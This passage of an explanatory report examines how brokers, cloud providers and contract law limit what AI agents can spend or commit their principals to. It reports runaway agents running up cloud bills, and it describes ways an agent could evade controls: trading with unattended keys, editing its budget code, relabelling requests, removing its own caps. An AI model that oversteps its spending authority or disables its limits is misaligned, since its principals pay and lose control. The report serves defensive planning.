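- By mid-November, Finder reported that agents could place "long equities, options and crypto orders", but no multi-leg options orders, which combine several options in one trade. Futures and event contracts were still unavailable.

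An agent can therefore trade options, but it is unclear whether it can sell one that it does not already own, because "long" in the November wording might describe only the shares or all three products. Robinhood's *Placing an options trade*, a November 2025 page for British customers, describes the rules for ordinary accounts. Customers with Level 2 permission can sell calls on shares they own and puts backed by cash. Level 3 adds spreads with limited risk, and neither level includes uncovered calls. If the same levels apply to agents in the US, an agent could sell some options, but the loss on each would be limited.

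The ban on multi-leg orders is a poor guide to which trades are risky. Claude's oil trade was a multi-leg order, and its second option reduced the cost without creating an open-ended loss. An agent that has to place the two halves separately could complete only one of them.

There is less evidence on margin. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, from July 2026, warns users that they could lose more than their initial investment if they open their agentic account as a margin account. But this agreement covered employees testing an unreleased version of Robinhood's in-app agent, so it does not bind customers, and Robinhood may have changed the design before launch. Neither Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, as of August, nor *Put institutional power to work*, its page for the in-app agent in late October, mentions margin, though the October page warns that some complex options strategies can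 lose more than the original investment. In early November, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed general margin and options agreements but no separate agreement for agents.

None of this rules out an agent borrowing. Suppose a principal puts $5,000 into a margin account and the agent borrows another $5,000 to buy $10,000 of one company's stock. If the price falls 60% overnight, the account loses $6,000 and the principal owes $1,000. Without margin, the agent could have bought only $5,000 of the stock and would have lost $3,000. Until Robinhood publishes a clear rule, a principal who wants to lose no more than the deposit should check before funding the account that it cannot borrow.

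Robinhood has promised to let agents trade futures, and its September announcement also included perpetual futures for eligible US customers. If agents could trade products like these, a separate account would no longer be enough to limit the loss to the deposit.

### Caps on orders and limits on losses

The AI Partition limits the total loss more clearly than any other arrangement in the table. The agent cannot borrow or sell short, so it must pay for its shares in full. If it can sell options at all, the ban on margin implies that shares or cash must back them. A customer who moves $1,000 into the partition can lose about $1,000, however many trades the agent makes. If the customer adds another $1,000 after a bad week, the limit rises to $2,000, as with Branden Jenkins's refilling wallet.

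This protection requires both the separate account and the ban on borrowing and short selling. An agent that cannot borrow can still lose everything in its principal's main account if it trades there, and an agent that can sell short could lose more than its separate account holds.

An order cap limits only the size of each order. Under Webull's default cap of $10,000, an agent can still invest all the money in a $60,000 account by placing six orders. The 1,000-share cap does not change this for shares priced above $10, because an order for those shares reaches the dollar cap first.

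The cap also applies only to the size of an order when the agent places it. If the account allows short selling, an agent could sell 200 shares short at $50 each, for a total of $10,000, and stay within both the $10,000 and 1,000-share caps. If the price then rises to $150, the principal has lost $20,000, and will lose more if the price keeps rising. Webull warns customers that options losses can also exceed the initial deposit.

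tastytrade's $50,000 cap applies to buying power, the amount that an account can still commit to new trades. An order's effect on buying power is roughly the security that it ties up, which can be much less than the possible loss. A broker might ask for a few thousand dollars of security for an uncovered call whose loss has no limit. That order could pass the cap easily, and so could the next one.

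Caps are still useful against single huge mistakes. A $10,000 cap on each transfer would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's mistaken $450,000 tip. tastytrade also guards against such mistakes by requiring an agent to run a trial of each order before placing it. The trial returns a confirmation code that lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order, so the agent cannot test an order for one share and then use the code to buy a thousand.

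But the same agent requests and uses the code, so tastytrade states that the code is not human approval. An unattended agent can repeat the procedure for every order.

TradeStation and Webull's hosted server require human confirmation, which can stop any order, including one that a cap would miss. But confirmation sets no dollar limit. A person who approves 30 sensible-looking trades one at a time may not notice that all 30 depend on the price of oil. They also have to approve a short sale before its eventual loss is known.

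### Stopping an agent and closing other routes

A principal who sees an agent going wrong will probably disconnect it first. At Interactive Brokers, this does not automatically cancel the agent's pending or partly filled orders. For example, an order to buy $800 of shares if the price falls to $40 can still go through after the principal revokes access. In the AI Partition, all the agent's orders expire at the end of the day, but the principal has to cancel them separately to stop them sooner. Any positions the agent has already opened remain open either way.

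Robinhood's July testing agreement took the same approach, and employees remained bound by any order that Robinhood had already received.

Automatically cancelling all pending orders would not always be safer, because some are stop-losses. Cancelling one changes the customer's risk at once, tastytrade warns, yet its server lets an agent cancel orders without the trial run it requires for new ones. An agent could therefore increase its principal's possible loss just by cancelling a stop-loss.

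The limits also apply only to the official connection. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", give it full control of the account "without any controls or limits". The warning probably refers to agents that log in and operate the website as the customer would, since it would otherwise seem to contradict the partition's restrictions. Such an agent can do whatever the customer can, which may include borrowing and selling short.

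Agents can also reach brokers that have no official agent service. Independent programmers have built servers that link agents to Charles Schwab and E*TRADE through connections the brokers offer to software developers. Schwab has not endorsed any of these servers, and its own planned service would let an agent check balances and do research but not move money.

At Webull, the safeguards depend on which connection the agent uses. A principal might choose the hosted server because it requires confirmation, but leave the keys for the local server on the computer where the agent runs. The agent could then use those keys to trade without asking. A principal can rely on a broker's limits only if the agent can't get any other password or key for the account.

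## Cloud and API services billed after use

An agent with access to a cloud account can run up a debt without depositing anything. A broker requires margin before it opens a leveraged position, but a cloud company will typically start a server on request and bill for it later. Many services that agents use through an API (application programming interface, a connection that lets one program use another company's service) also bill after use.

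### Metering as a loan

Under postpaid billing, a charge goes through four steps:

1. A meter records each unit of use, such as an hour of server time or a million tokens.
2. The provider's billing system multiplies the units by their price.
3. It adds the result to the customer's total for the month.
4. The provider sends an invoice or charges the customer's card.

The provider is extending credit to the customer from the first step to the last. The company with the $5-an-hour servers never applied for that credit, and nobody agreed on a limit.

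Some providers do set a maximum. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, OpenAI gives each organisation an approved monthly usage limit based on its usage tier, separate from any limits the customer chooses. Like a credit card limit, it reflects how much use OpenAI will allow, which may be far more than the customer can afford.

Billing reports also lag behind what an account owes. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs usually appear in billing reports within a day but sometimes take longer. An agent could check the report before every purchase and find it almost empty when the account already owed thousands of dollars. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers reports practitioners' warnings that cloud billing runs roughly a day behind what agents spend.

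### What alerts, quotas, rate limits and caps can stop

Quotas and rate limits restrict how fast money is spent, a hard cap ends the spending sooner, and an alert does neither. The table shows how each would affect the company's servers.

| Control | What the provider does | Effect on the servers' bill |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at $500 | Sends a message after about 100 hours | None, so it reaches $3,600 in 30 days |
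| Resource quota | Refuses to start any more servers | Keeps it at $5 an hour, which is still $3,600 in 30 days |
| Rate limit | Refuses requests above a set number per minute | Probably none, because running servers cost money without new requests |
| Hard cap at $500 | Stops the servers after about 100 hours | Holds it to about $500 |

A quota can still prevent a much larger bill. Without one, the agent could start ten times as many servers, and the company would owe $36,000 by the end of the month.

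Rate limits suit services that charge per request, but requests vary enormously in cost. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, notes that a five-word prompt can trigger complex operations and a large charge, so requests per second no longer predict the bill.

According to *Cost Alerting & Budgets* (2026), a set of course notes, quotas work instantly, a provider's cap takes minutes and a cloud budget alert takes hours. The notes also recommend building a budget into the agent's code, so that the program adds up the cost of each call and halts when the total reaches a limit. In their demonstration, a loop with a 50-cent limit stopped in fewer than ten calls.

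The code can enforce a budget without waiting for the provider to report usage. However, it counts only the calls that pass through it, so it would miss a server that the agent started some other way. An agent that can edit the code might also be able to remove the budget.

### How far a bill can pass its cap

A hard cap reacts to spending that the provider has already counted, and it then takes time to work. The bill will therefore usually pass the cap by some amount:

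**Overshoot = spending rate × (metering delay + stopping delay) + requests in progress + charges for resources that persist**

The metering delay is the time between a use and its appearance in the total that the provider checks against the cap. The stopping delay is the time the provider then needs to block further use. The provider may finish requests already in progress and charge for them. Resources that persist, such as stored data, continue to cost money after the rest of the service stops.

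Suppose an agent with a $1,000 cap spends $50,000 an hour. It reaches the cap in 72 seconds. If metering takes six minutes and stopping takes another four, the agent spends about $8,300 more in those ten minutes. Thirty unfinished requests at $3.30 each would add $99, and storage at $2 a day would add $40 over the remaining 20 days of the month. The principal would owe about $9,470, more than nine times the cap.

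The formula does not include the size of the cap, so lowering the cap from $1,000 to $100 would save $900 but leave the overshoot unchanged. The next table, which omits the formula's last two terms, shows that the rate and the delay matter far more.

| Total delay | Overshoot at $5 an hour | At $272 an hour | At $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.08 | $5 | $833 |
| 10 minutes | $0.83 | $45 | $8,333 |
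| 8 hours | $40 | $2,177 | $400,000 |
| 24 hours | $120 | $6,531 | $1,200,000 |

The middle column shows the average rate at which the agent on the DN42 hobby network spent its operator's money. The $6,531 bill built up in 24 hours, so even a $100 cap might have failed to limit it if the cap relied on day-old billing data. The largest figures in the last column are less realistic, because a provider's own quotas would probably limit spending first.

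To keep a bill under a fixed amount, a principal needs to limit the spending rate as well as the total. If the rate can't exceed r and the total delay is d, the cap should be no higher than the budget minus r × d, and slightly lower to allow for the other two terms. With a $1,000 budget and a ten-minute delay, a quota that limits spending to $3,000 an hour allows a cap of at most $500. At $6,000 an hour, the overshoot could use up the whole budget, so no cap would be low enough.

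Google Cloud advises customers to set their caps slightly below their absolute limit. A small margin works for slow spending, but at $50,000 an hour the cap would have to be about $8,300 below the limit.

### Runaway agents and stolen keys

The rate of $50,000 an hour comes from a real case. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes an accounting agent that made over 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges in under an hour. Pogorelec (2026) used the case as the headline of her article, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

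These figures imply more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. A rate limit of one call a second would have kept spending to about $12,000 an hour. Adding a $1,000 cap that took effect ten minutes after it was reached would have reduced the bill to about $3,000. Together, the two controls would have prevented most of the loss, but neither would have been enough on its own.

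The DN42 agent spent far more slowly and had more time to do it. The blogger Lan Tian followed it from its first message on May 9, 2026. Lan Tian's original account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), reports that the agent asked the network's administrators to register it because its instructions stopped it from writing code in their repositories. The agent added that its AWS key would expire the following week.

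The expiry date was a weak safeguard, because a week at $272 an hour comes to about $45,700. An expired key also blocks only new commands, so existing servers keep running. A quota of one small server would have been a better safeguard, since the main problem was the agent's five oversized servers.

Other people can raise a metered bill too. Lan Tian describes people on the network trying to mislead the agent, including by wasting its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours.

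Thieves can spend even more. Wiggers reports that a three-person agency received a $14,000 AWS bill for one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant and Google's threat researchers have seen fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a day. The victims included banks, shops, and technology and transport companies on three continents.

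These thefts matter to anyone who gives an agent a key, even though they aren't mistakes by agents. Whoever holds the key can use the same credit, so the principal's exposure depends on what the key allows as well as on what the agent is likely to do.

### Who pays for a runaway bill

AWS forgave 71% of the DN42 operator's bill, but the servers had run, so it could have demanded full payment. Google Cloud warns customers that they remain responsible for any costs that exceed a cap because of reporting delays.

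Billing errors are different because the customer doesn't owe the money. In 2025, a fault in Google's billing system left some developers with bills of more than $70,000 for services they had never used, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Those developers could ask Google to correct a mistake, but the DN42 operator owed the money and could only ask for a favour. A principal deciding how much an agent may risk should therefore count the full bill.

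### Prepaid credit and automatic refills

With prepaid credit, the customer in effect lends to the provider by paying before using the service. Heaton recommends it where a provider offers no cap. Buying $1,000 of credit and switching off automatic top-ups works as a hard cap, because the service stops when the credit runs out.

Automatic top-ups remove that protection, as the weekend with Branden Jenkins's wallet showed. The token seller still gets its money in advance, but if the customer pays by credit card, the card company is lending it. The agent's limit is then the credit remaining on the card. With $20,000 available, a wallet could refill 20 times before the card company refused a payment. At the accounting agent's pace, each refill would last 72 seconds.

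### AWS spend limits

Until 2026, customers of the largest cloud companies generally had to build their own spending caps. In September 2024, AWS released a free add-on, Budget Controls for AWS, which sent an email at 80% of a budget and took action at 90%. It first covered only AWS's virtual servers. An update added some databases, but storage and networking charges could still accumulate.

On September 16, 2026, AWS announced spend limits, which cap a customer's monthly bill for a project (a container for a set of resources). If a project reaches its limit, AWS stops everything in it but keeps the data. The customer can restart the project by raising the limit. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data.

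A customer can't set the limit below $20 or a conservative estimate of the project's likely spending that month, whichever is higher. AWS bases the estimate on the month's spending so far, the resources now running and the previous month's activity.

A principal who sets a $20 limit before giving an agent access may be able to keep it there, but if the agent has already started five large servers, the principal will have to stop them before AWS accepts a low limit. Because a high total for the previous month becomes the minimum, runaway spending in one month could also prevent the principal from setting a tight limit for the next.

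AWS also offers three optional controls that act before the limit, based on a forecast of when the project will reach it:

- About seven days before, AWS stops new resources from launching.
- About five days before, it pauses idle resources.
- About four days before, it pauses the resources that cost the most.

These stages suit a bill that grows steadily. An agent that spends $272 an hour can use up a $500 limit in under two hours, so the customer would not have a week to act in stages. The control for idle resources would also help little, because AWS looks for 14 days of low activity and the agent's servers would be new. The last control is the most useful against a runaway agent, but it can be drastic. "Pausing" certain customised AI models deletes them, so the customer would have to train them again.

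AWS apparently does not bill for some usage past the limit, at least until the customer restarts the paused project. Its documentation describes the limit as a ceiling on costs before tax, and when a customer restarts a project, the minimum new limit includes "any usage that was not charged". Because the limit excludes tax, a $1,000 limit could still mean a bill of $1,200 at a sales tax rate of 20%.

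Few customers may have been able to use any of this by early December, because AWS began with a limited release. On December 4, the consultancy Convective still wrote that AWS offers no hard limit for an account. Its *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* recommends building one from early alerts, automatic blocks on new resources, separate accounts, limits on the regions an account can use, and rules that shut down temporary resources. A cap built this way is subject to delays because AWS updates its budget data only a few times a day.

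### Google Cloud spend caps

Google began with its AI models. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced monthly caps for projects using the Gemini API on March 16. In July, Google Cloud introduced a preview of caps for several services, and InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that all customers could use them by November. (Accounts bought through a reseller are an exception.)

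Each cap covers one service in one project. The four eligible services are the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform and two products for running customers' code, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Ordinary virtual servers are not eligible, so an agent that rented five oversized servers from Google Cloud, as the DN42 agent did from AWS, could run up a similar bill even with every available cap in place.

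Several caps can also add up to a large sum. If each of the four services has a $1,000 monthly cap in each of three projects, an agent could spend $12,000 in a month before exceeding any cap. If the agent can create a fourth project, that project has no cap until somebody sets one.

When spending passes a cap, Google Cloud blocks new requests to the service, finishes those already running and bills the customer for the overshoot. It also keeps charging for storage and fixed commitments. Nambi promised that caps on AI services would take effect within minutes. This is possible because Google estimates costs from list prices instead of waiting for final figures. Where Google has no quick estimate for a service, the cap takes effect only once ordinary cost data arrives, which can take a day.

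Because the cap is measured at list prices, it is stricter for customers with discounts. A customer with a 30% discount would reach a $1,000 cap when the actual cost was $700, which is inconvenient but does not create a debt.

A change by Google weakens the cap for unattended agents. In the July preview, a block stayed in place until someone lifted it, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. Now the block ends automatically at the start of the next month, so a faulty agent that keeps retrying its request can begin spending again while its principal is on holiday. A $1,000 monthly cap permits $12,000 a year, plus up to twelve overshoots.

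Lifting a block by hand carries a bigger risk, because the cap won't take effect again that month unless someone also raises its amount. If an agent reaches a $1,000 cap on the tenth and an employee lifts the block without raising the cap, the agent has no cap for the rest of the month. Raising the cap to $1,500 would restore the service and keep a limit in place.

Moving a project to a different billing account deletes its caps and removes any block in force. A principal should therefore make sure that the agent can't lift or edit caps or change billing accounts. Google lets customers manage caps through an API, so an agent with the wrong permissions might be able to remove its own limit.

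### Limits on AI models and gateways

Companies that sell access to AI models have simpler limits, because they can refuse the next request and have no servers to shut down. OpenAI lets customers set a hard monthly limit for an organisation or a project, but says that spending can slightly exceed it. Customers have to switch on the hard limit; otherwise, the monthly figure only triggers alerts. Anthropic offers limits for an organisation and for individual workspaces within it, according to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026).

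A principal whose agent uses several models can instead send all the requests through a gateway, a service that forwards them to the model companies. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, its gateway estimates the cost of each request and blocks further requests once the total reaches a limit. These limits are "eventually consistent", meaning the recorded total can briefly lag behind actual spending. Cloudflare adds a request's cost only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit.

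Cloudflare can also give each agent its own budget by reading a label attached to its requests. Each new label gets a new budget, so an agent that can write its own label could get around a $100 limit by changing it. The principal's system should therefore add the label. The agent also should not have a key that lets it call the model company directly, because requests that bypass the gateway don't count towards the limit.

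The table compares these controls.

| Control | What it covers | At the limit | Who bears the overshoot | When use can resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS spend limit | One project | AWS stops all its resources | Apparently AWS, at least at first | When the customer raises the limit |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One of four services in one project | Google blocks new requests | The customer | Next month, or when someone lifts the block |
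| OpenAI hard limit | An organisation or a project | Requests fail | Probably the customer, though the amount should be small | Next month, or when the customer raises the limit |
| Cloudflare spend limit | Requests sent through the gateway | Requests fail or go to a cheaper model | The customer, since the model has already run | When the chosen period ends |

An agent that uses Cloudflare's option to switch to a cheaper model keeps working and adding to the bill. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much, an agent that spent $100 an hour will spend $10 an hour. A limit that covers only the expensive model will never stop the spending, so the principal needs a second limit that covers both models.

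### Whether caps should be on by default

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison argues that agents have made it much easier to start software that costs money. He wants hard caps to apply by default, but would let customers tick a prominent box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges. He also wants agents to steer inexperienced people towards services that have caps.

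Providers are cautious about caps mainly because a cap can take a working service offline. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt live services. AWS sets its minimum because hitting a limit is "a disruptive experience", and it recommends spend limits mainly for experiments and learning. The coding-tool company Kilo promises never to block its users with a spending limit, and its *Stop looking for AI coding spending* argues that caps interrupt the work customers are paying for.

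Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He gives no evidence, and the preference surely depends on the service. An online shop that earns $2,000 an hour loses more from one hour offline than the DN42 agent spent in seven hours. Heaton suggests separating services that should stop from those that must stay up, and capping spending on the first group. That group would include a prototype but not a live shop on its busiest day.

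Caps can also stop a service because of a billing error or an attack. Shanklin (2026) reported in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* that a fault at AWS in July 2026 made some customers' estimated bills jump from a few cents to billions of dollars. Amazon said the estimates did not reflect actual usage or charges. A cap that relied on them would have shut down services that were well within budget. An attacker could also flood a business with requests until it reaches its cap, which would limit the bill but cause an outage.

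These objections are much weaker for an agent with its own project. If the agent reaches its limit, only its own work stops, and the shop stays open. Heaton recommends separate projects for experiments and a separate key and limit for each automated tool. The exception is an agent that runs part of the live service, because stopping it would also stop customers' orders.

Defaults matter most to customers who never look at the settings. These customers are more likely to be hobbyists and small firms than companies with staff who manage their cloud accounts, and a bill of several thousand dollars would hurt them more. This favours Willison's proposal, at least for new accounts, because a beginner may not know that a cap exists, while a large company can easily remove one by ticking a box.

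The proposal is harder to apply to existing customers. A provider would have to choose a spending limit for each one, and limits set too low could shut down thousands of working services on the same day. New accounts have no services to interrupt, so a provider could start them at $50 or $100 a month and let customers raise the limit as they grow. The new caps at AWS and Google Cloud, by contrast, apply only to customers who create them.

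## Subscriptions and fixed-term commitments

A usage cap can limit a bill only if it depends on use. A fixed-term subscription costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, so blocking the service saves nothing. The agent's data subscription cost $50 on the first day and left the company owing another $550. Some cloud contracts create debts of hundreds of thousands of dollars with no upfront payment.

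### The cost of leaving

Sellers use several arrangements that can look alike on the day an agent signs up:

- A monthly subscription continues until the customer cancels it.
- An annual contract paid monthly binds the customer for the whole year.
- An automatically renewing contract starts a new term unless the customer gives notice in time.
- A free trial turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels before it ends.
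- A minimum-spend commitment obliges the customer to pay a set amount each hour, month or year, even if it uses less.

In each case, the least the principal can lawfully pay is:

**Exit cost = payments due before the earliest lawful exit + any exit fee**

The table applies this to a price of $50 a month. In the formulas, p is the monthly price, n is the number of months in a term and F is the exit fee.

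| Arrangement | Exit cost | At $50 a month, with no exit fee |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | p × months until a cancellation takes effect + F | $50 |
| Annual contract paid monthly | 12p, or p × months until an early exit + F if the contract allows one | $600 |
| Automatically renewing term | np + F before the notice deadline, 2np + F after it | $600, then $1,200 for a one-year term |
| Free trial | Nothing before the deadline, then p × minimum number of paid months + F | $0, then $50 or more |
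| Minimum spend of p a month | np + F | $600 for a one-year term, even with no use |

Leaving a contract early can cost less than staying, even with an exit fee. If the annual contract let the company leave after one month by paying half of the remaining instalments, the company would pay $50 for the first month and $275 to leave, for a total of $325 instead of $600.

The exit cost is accurate only if somebody cancels on time. If nobody does, the charges continue, and the monthly subscription in the table costs $1,800 over three years.

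Automatic renewal is harder to control because it creates a debt without any action by the agent that a control could check. Suppose the data contract renews on December 31 unless the company gives 60 days' notice, which makes November 1 the deadline. If nobody gives notice by then, on November 2 the company owes $600 for a second year, although no money has moved.

### Free trials

*Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines a negative option as any sales term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence as permission to charge. Free trials generate the most complaints, because the later price can be far higher than the initial price. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the website JustAnswer advertised access for $1 to $5 but charged monthly fees of up to $125. An agent that joined ten services on those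 terms would spend at most $50 on the first day, but its principal could owe up to $1,250 a month afterwards.

Card networks require merchants to warn cardholders before the first charge that follows a trial. Visa merchants must send a cancellation link at least seven days ahead, and Mastercard merchants must send notice three to seven days ahead. But if the agent signed up with its own email address, the warning will go to an inbox that the principal may never open. A principal who disconnects the agent during the trial may not know that there is a deadline to cancel.

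### How a Savings Plan reaches $262,800

A customer who buys an AWS Savings Plan commits to spending a set amount per hour on computing for one or three years. In return, AWS gives discounts of up to 72%, according to CIO Dive. The customer can pay all, part or none of the total upfront.

Suppose an agent buys a three-year plan at $10 an hour with no upfront payment. Three years of 365 days contain 26,280 hours, so the commitment is $262,800.

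| Time since the plan started | Hours | Charges so far | Charges still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $262,800 |
| 1 day | 24 | $240 | $262,560 |
| 30 days | 720 | $7,200 | $255,600 |
| 1 year | 8,760 | $87,600 | $175,200 |
| 3 years | 26,280 | $262,800 | $0 |

A control that checked only the first day's charges would find $240, well within a $1,000 budget, even though the full commitment is about 263 times that budget.

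AWS puts the $10 towards the company's servers at the discounted prices, and charges ordinary prices only for use beyond the commitment. At a 50% discount, $10 covers computing that would normally cost $20, so the plan saves money if the company uses more than half of what it covers. More generally, with a discount of d, the company saves money if it uses more than a fraction 1 − d of what the plan covers. It can't carry unused commitment from one hour to the next, so heavy use during the day doesn't make up for low use at night.

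Buying a plan might therefore seem sensible to an agent trying to save money. The company's servers cost $5 an hour, or $3,600 for a 30-day project. A plan at $2.50 an hour would cut that bill to $1,800. But a three-year plan at that rate costs $65,700, and the company would pay the other $63,900 after the project had ended. The agent would still appear to have done well if it were judged by its first monthly bill.

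Software already buys these plans automatically. The cloud-cost company Vantage offers a tool that does so for customers who opt in and choose a one-year or three-year term. AWS also recommends plans, and its *Cost Optimization Hub now supports Savings Plans and reservations preferences* (2025) explains how customers can tailor the recommendations to their preferred term and payment option. An agent may follow such a recommendation without having been told that the customer's project will end next month.

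### Returning a plan

Until March 2024, a customer who bought the wrong Savings Plan had no way to back out. AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan* now allows a return if the purchase meets all of these conditions:

- The commitment is $100 an hour or less.
- The customer bought the plan within the last seven days.
- The calendar month of the purchase, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), has not ended.
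- The customer has not reached its annual limit on returns.

AWS allows up to ten returns a year for each management account, the account at the top of a customer's organisation, according to the Chinese edition of its *Quotas and restrictions*.

Because of the calendar condition, if an agent buys a plan at 11 p.m. UTC on October 31, its principal has one hour to return it instead of seven days. The annual limit matters if an agent repeats a mistake. If an agent bought eleven plans at $10 an hour each, the company could return ten but would still owe $262,800 on the last. An agent can return a plan through AWS's API, but this requires a specific permission, so an agent that can buy a plan may not be able to return it.

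Microsoft and Google sell similar one- or three-year contracts that are harder to cancel. Microsoft states in its Azure documentation for China that all savings plan purchases are final. Google sells committed use discounts, under which a customer commits to either an hourly amount of spending or a quantity of computing resources, and it generally doesn't allow cancellation. A customer who commits to $10 an hour for three years would owe any of the three companies $262,800, but only AWS gives the customer a week to reconsider.

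A Savings Plan does at least end by itself when the term expires. AWS then charges ordinary prices, and a customer who wants the discount again has to buy another plan.

### Why usage caps miss these debts

According to Nambi, Google Cloud keeps charging for fixed commitments after a spend cap takes effect, including committed use discounts and Provisioned Throughput, which reserves capacity on an AI model for a flat fee. The caps don't cover subscriptions, such as those for Gemini Enterprise.

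A cap can make a commitment more wasteful, because Google Cloud also pauses usage that the commitment already covers. Suppose a company has a $1,000 monthly cap on a service and a commitment to it that costs $2,000 a month. Once the cap takes effect, the company can't use the capacity it committed to but still owes the $2,000.

AWS's new spend limits are harder to interpret because the instructions for setting one don't mention Savings Plans. The instructions do mention one fixed purchase, internet domains. AWS checks a domain's price before the customer is committed and blocks the purchase if the price doesn't fit within the limit.

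Other AWS documents suggest that a project with a spend limit can't buy a Savings Plan at all. AWS's lists of supported services for the new type of account that offers spend limits don't include Savings Plans. To use an unlisted service, the customer must activate what AWS calls advanced features. Activation is irreversible, and AWS then removes any spend limit and doesn't allow a new one. The permissions in AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* fit this reading, because they exempt Savings Plans from a block on AWS's Northern Virginia region only after activation.

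If so, an AWS customer can't have both a spend limit and Savings Plans. But the evidence is indirect, and a principal shouldn't rely on the limit to prevent a purchase. As a project nears its limit, AWS can block a long list of actions, including reserving new capacity for AI models, but the list doesn't include buying a Savings Plan.

A principal can block the purchase more directly by withholding the separate AWS permission for it, CreateSavingsPlan. An agent without that permission could still start servers, but it could not commit its principal to paying for three years of them.

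### Why cancelling a card leaves the debt

A principal who notices an unwanted subscription might cancel the card or empty the account that pays for it. This stops the seller from collecting the money that way, but it doesn't end the contract.

Suppose the agent had paid for the one-year data subscription with a virtual card that held only $50. The first $50 payment would go through and the next eleven would fail, but the company would still owe $550. The seller could suspend the service and pursue the company for the money, and the contract might let it add late fees or demand all the remaining instalments at once. The card's records would show only $50 of spending and eleven refused payments, so the control would appear to have worked.

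A refused payment is less serious on a monthly subscription. Many sellers stop the service when a payment fails, so no further charges build up. But the terms may allow charges to continue, so cancelling is safer than relying on the seller to stop the service.

With a Savings Plan, the charges would continue at $10 an hour after the card stopped working. AWS can also suspend an account with unpaid bills, so an unwanted plan could take the company's other services offline.

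### Cancellation rights in the United States

US law regulates how sellers get consent and handle cancellations, but it doesn't limit how much a customer can owe. The main federal law for online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. As Rijo explains, it requires sellers that use a negative option to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

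In October 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. On July 8, 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for any rule with an economic impact above $100 million. The court did not rule on the substance.

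The decision restored a 1973 rule that covers only plans such as book clubs, in which the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) describes the law on all other plans as a patchwork of ROSCA, the FTC's general powers, telemarketing rules and state renewal laws.

The FTC started again in March 2026, asking the public to comment by April 13 on whether and how to amend the old rule. BCLP, in *I'm Not Dead Yet*, expects the process to take years. The FTC is still bringing cases under ROSCA, including one in 2025 over Uber's subscription service. Some local governments have gone further. New York City's own click-to-cancel rule took effect on October 1, 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

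These laws help most when a seller hides its terms or obstructs cancellation. They would do much less for a principal whose agent accepted a clearly labelled one-year contract. An easy cancellation button might stop the contract from renewing but leave the principal bound for the rest of the year.

Businesses also have less protection than consumers. The FTC's 2024 rule would have covered sales to businesses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. JD Supra's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* reports that the agency is now asking whether a new rule should exempt such sales. ROSCA refers to consumers, but the FTC relied on it in a 2022 case about a payment processor's contracts with small businesses.

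### Withdrawal rights in Europe

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive usually gives consumers who sign up for a service online 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, a right that US federal law generally doesn't provide. They may have to pay for any service already used. Since June 19, 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function.

A free trial can outlast the EU's 14-day withdrawal period. In a 2023 case about the tutoring website Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a consumer gets only one right of withdrawal when a trial turns into a paid subscription, as long as the seller clearly disclosed the later price at the start. With a 30-day trial, that right would expire 16 days before the paid period began. The consumer could still cancel during the trial, but an agent that failed to cancel might leave its principal owing a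 full year's fees.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 deals with this problem more directly. It provides for reminders before renewals and a new 14-day cooling-off period when a trial becomes a paid subscription or a contract renews for a year or more. In 2025 the government postponed these rules until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

The EU and UK rights protect only consumers, meaning people who buy mainly for purposes outside their trade or profession. Someone whose agent subscribes to a film service for home use would usually qualify. The company in the example would not, and neither would a freelancer whose agent bought the same data subscription for work. Unless national law gives businesses extra protection, both would have to rely on the contract's cancellation terms.

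## Contracts and invoices that bind the principal

When the agent accepted the supplier's $700 invoice, the company owed the money even though no employee had read the terms. The law in most places accepts that software can commit a company in this way. The law is less clear on what happens when an agent agrees to something its principal had forbidden, such as an order for twenty times its budget.

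### Statutes on electronic agents

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 covers electronic agents, which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person.

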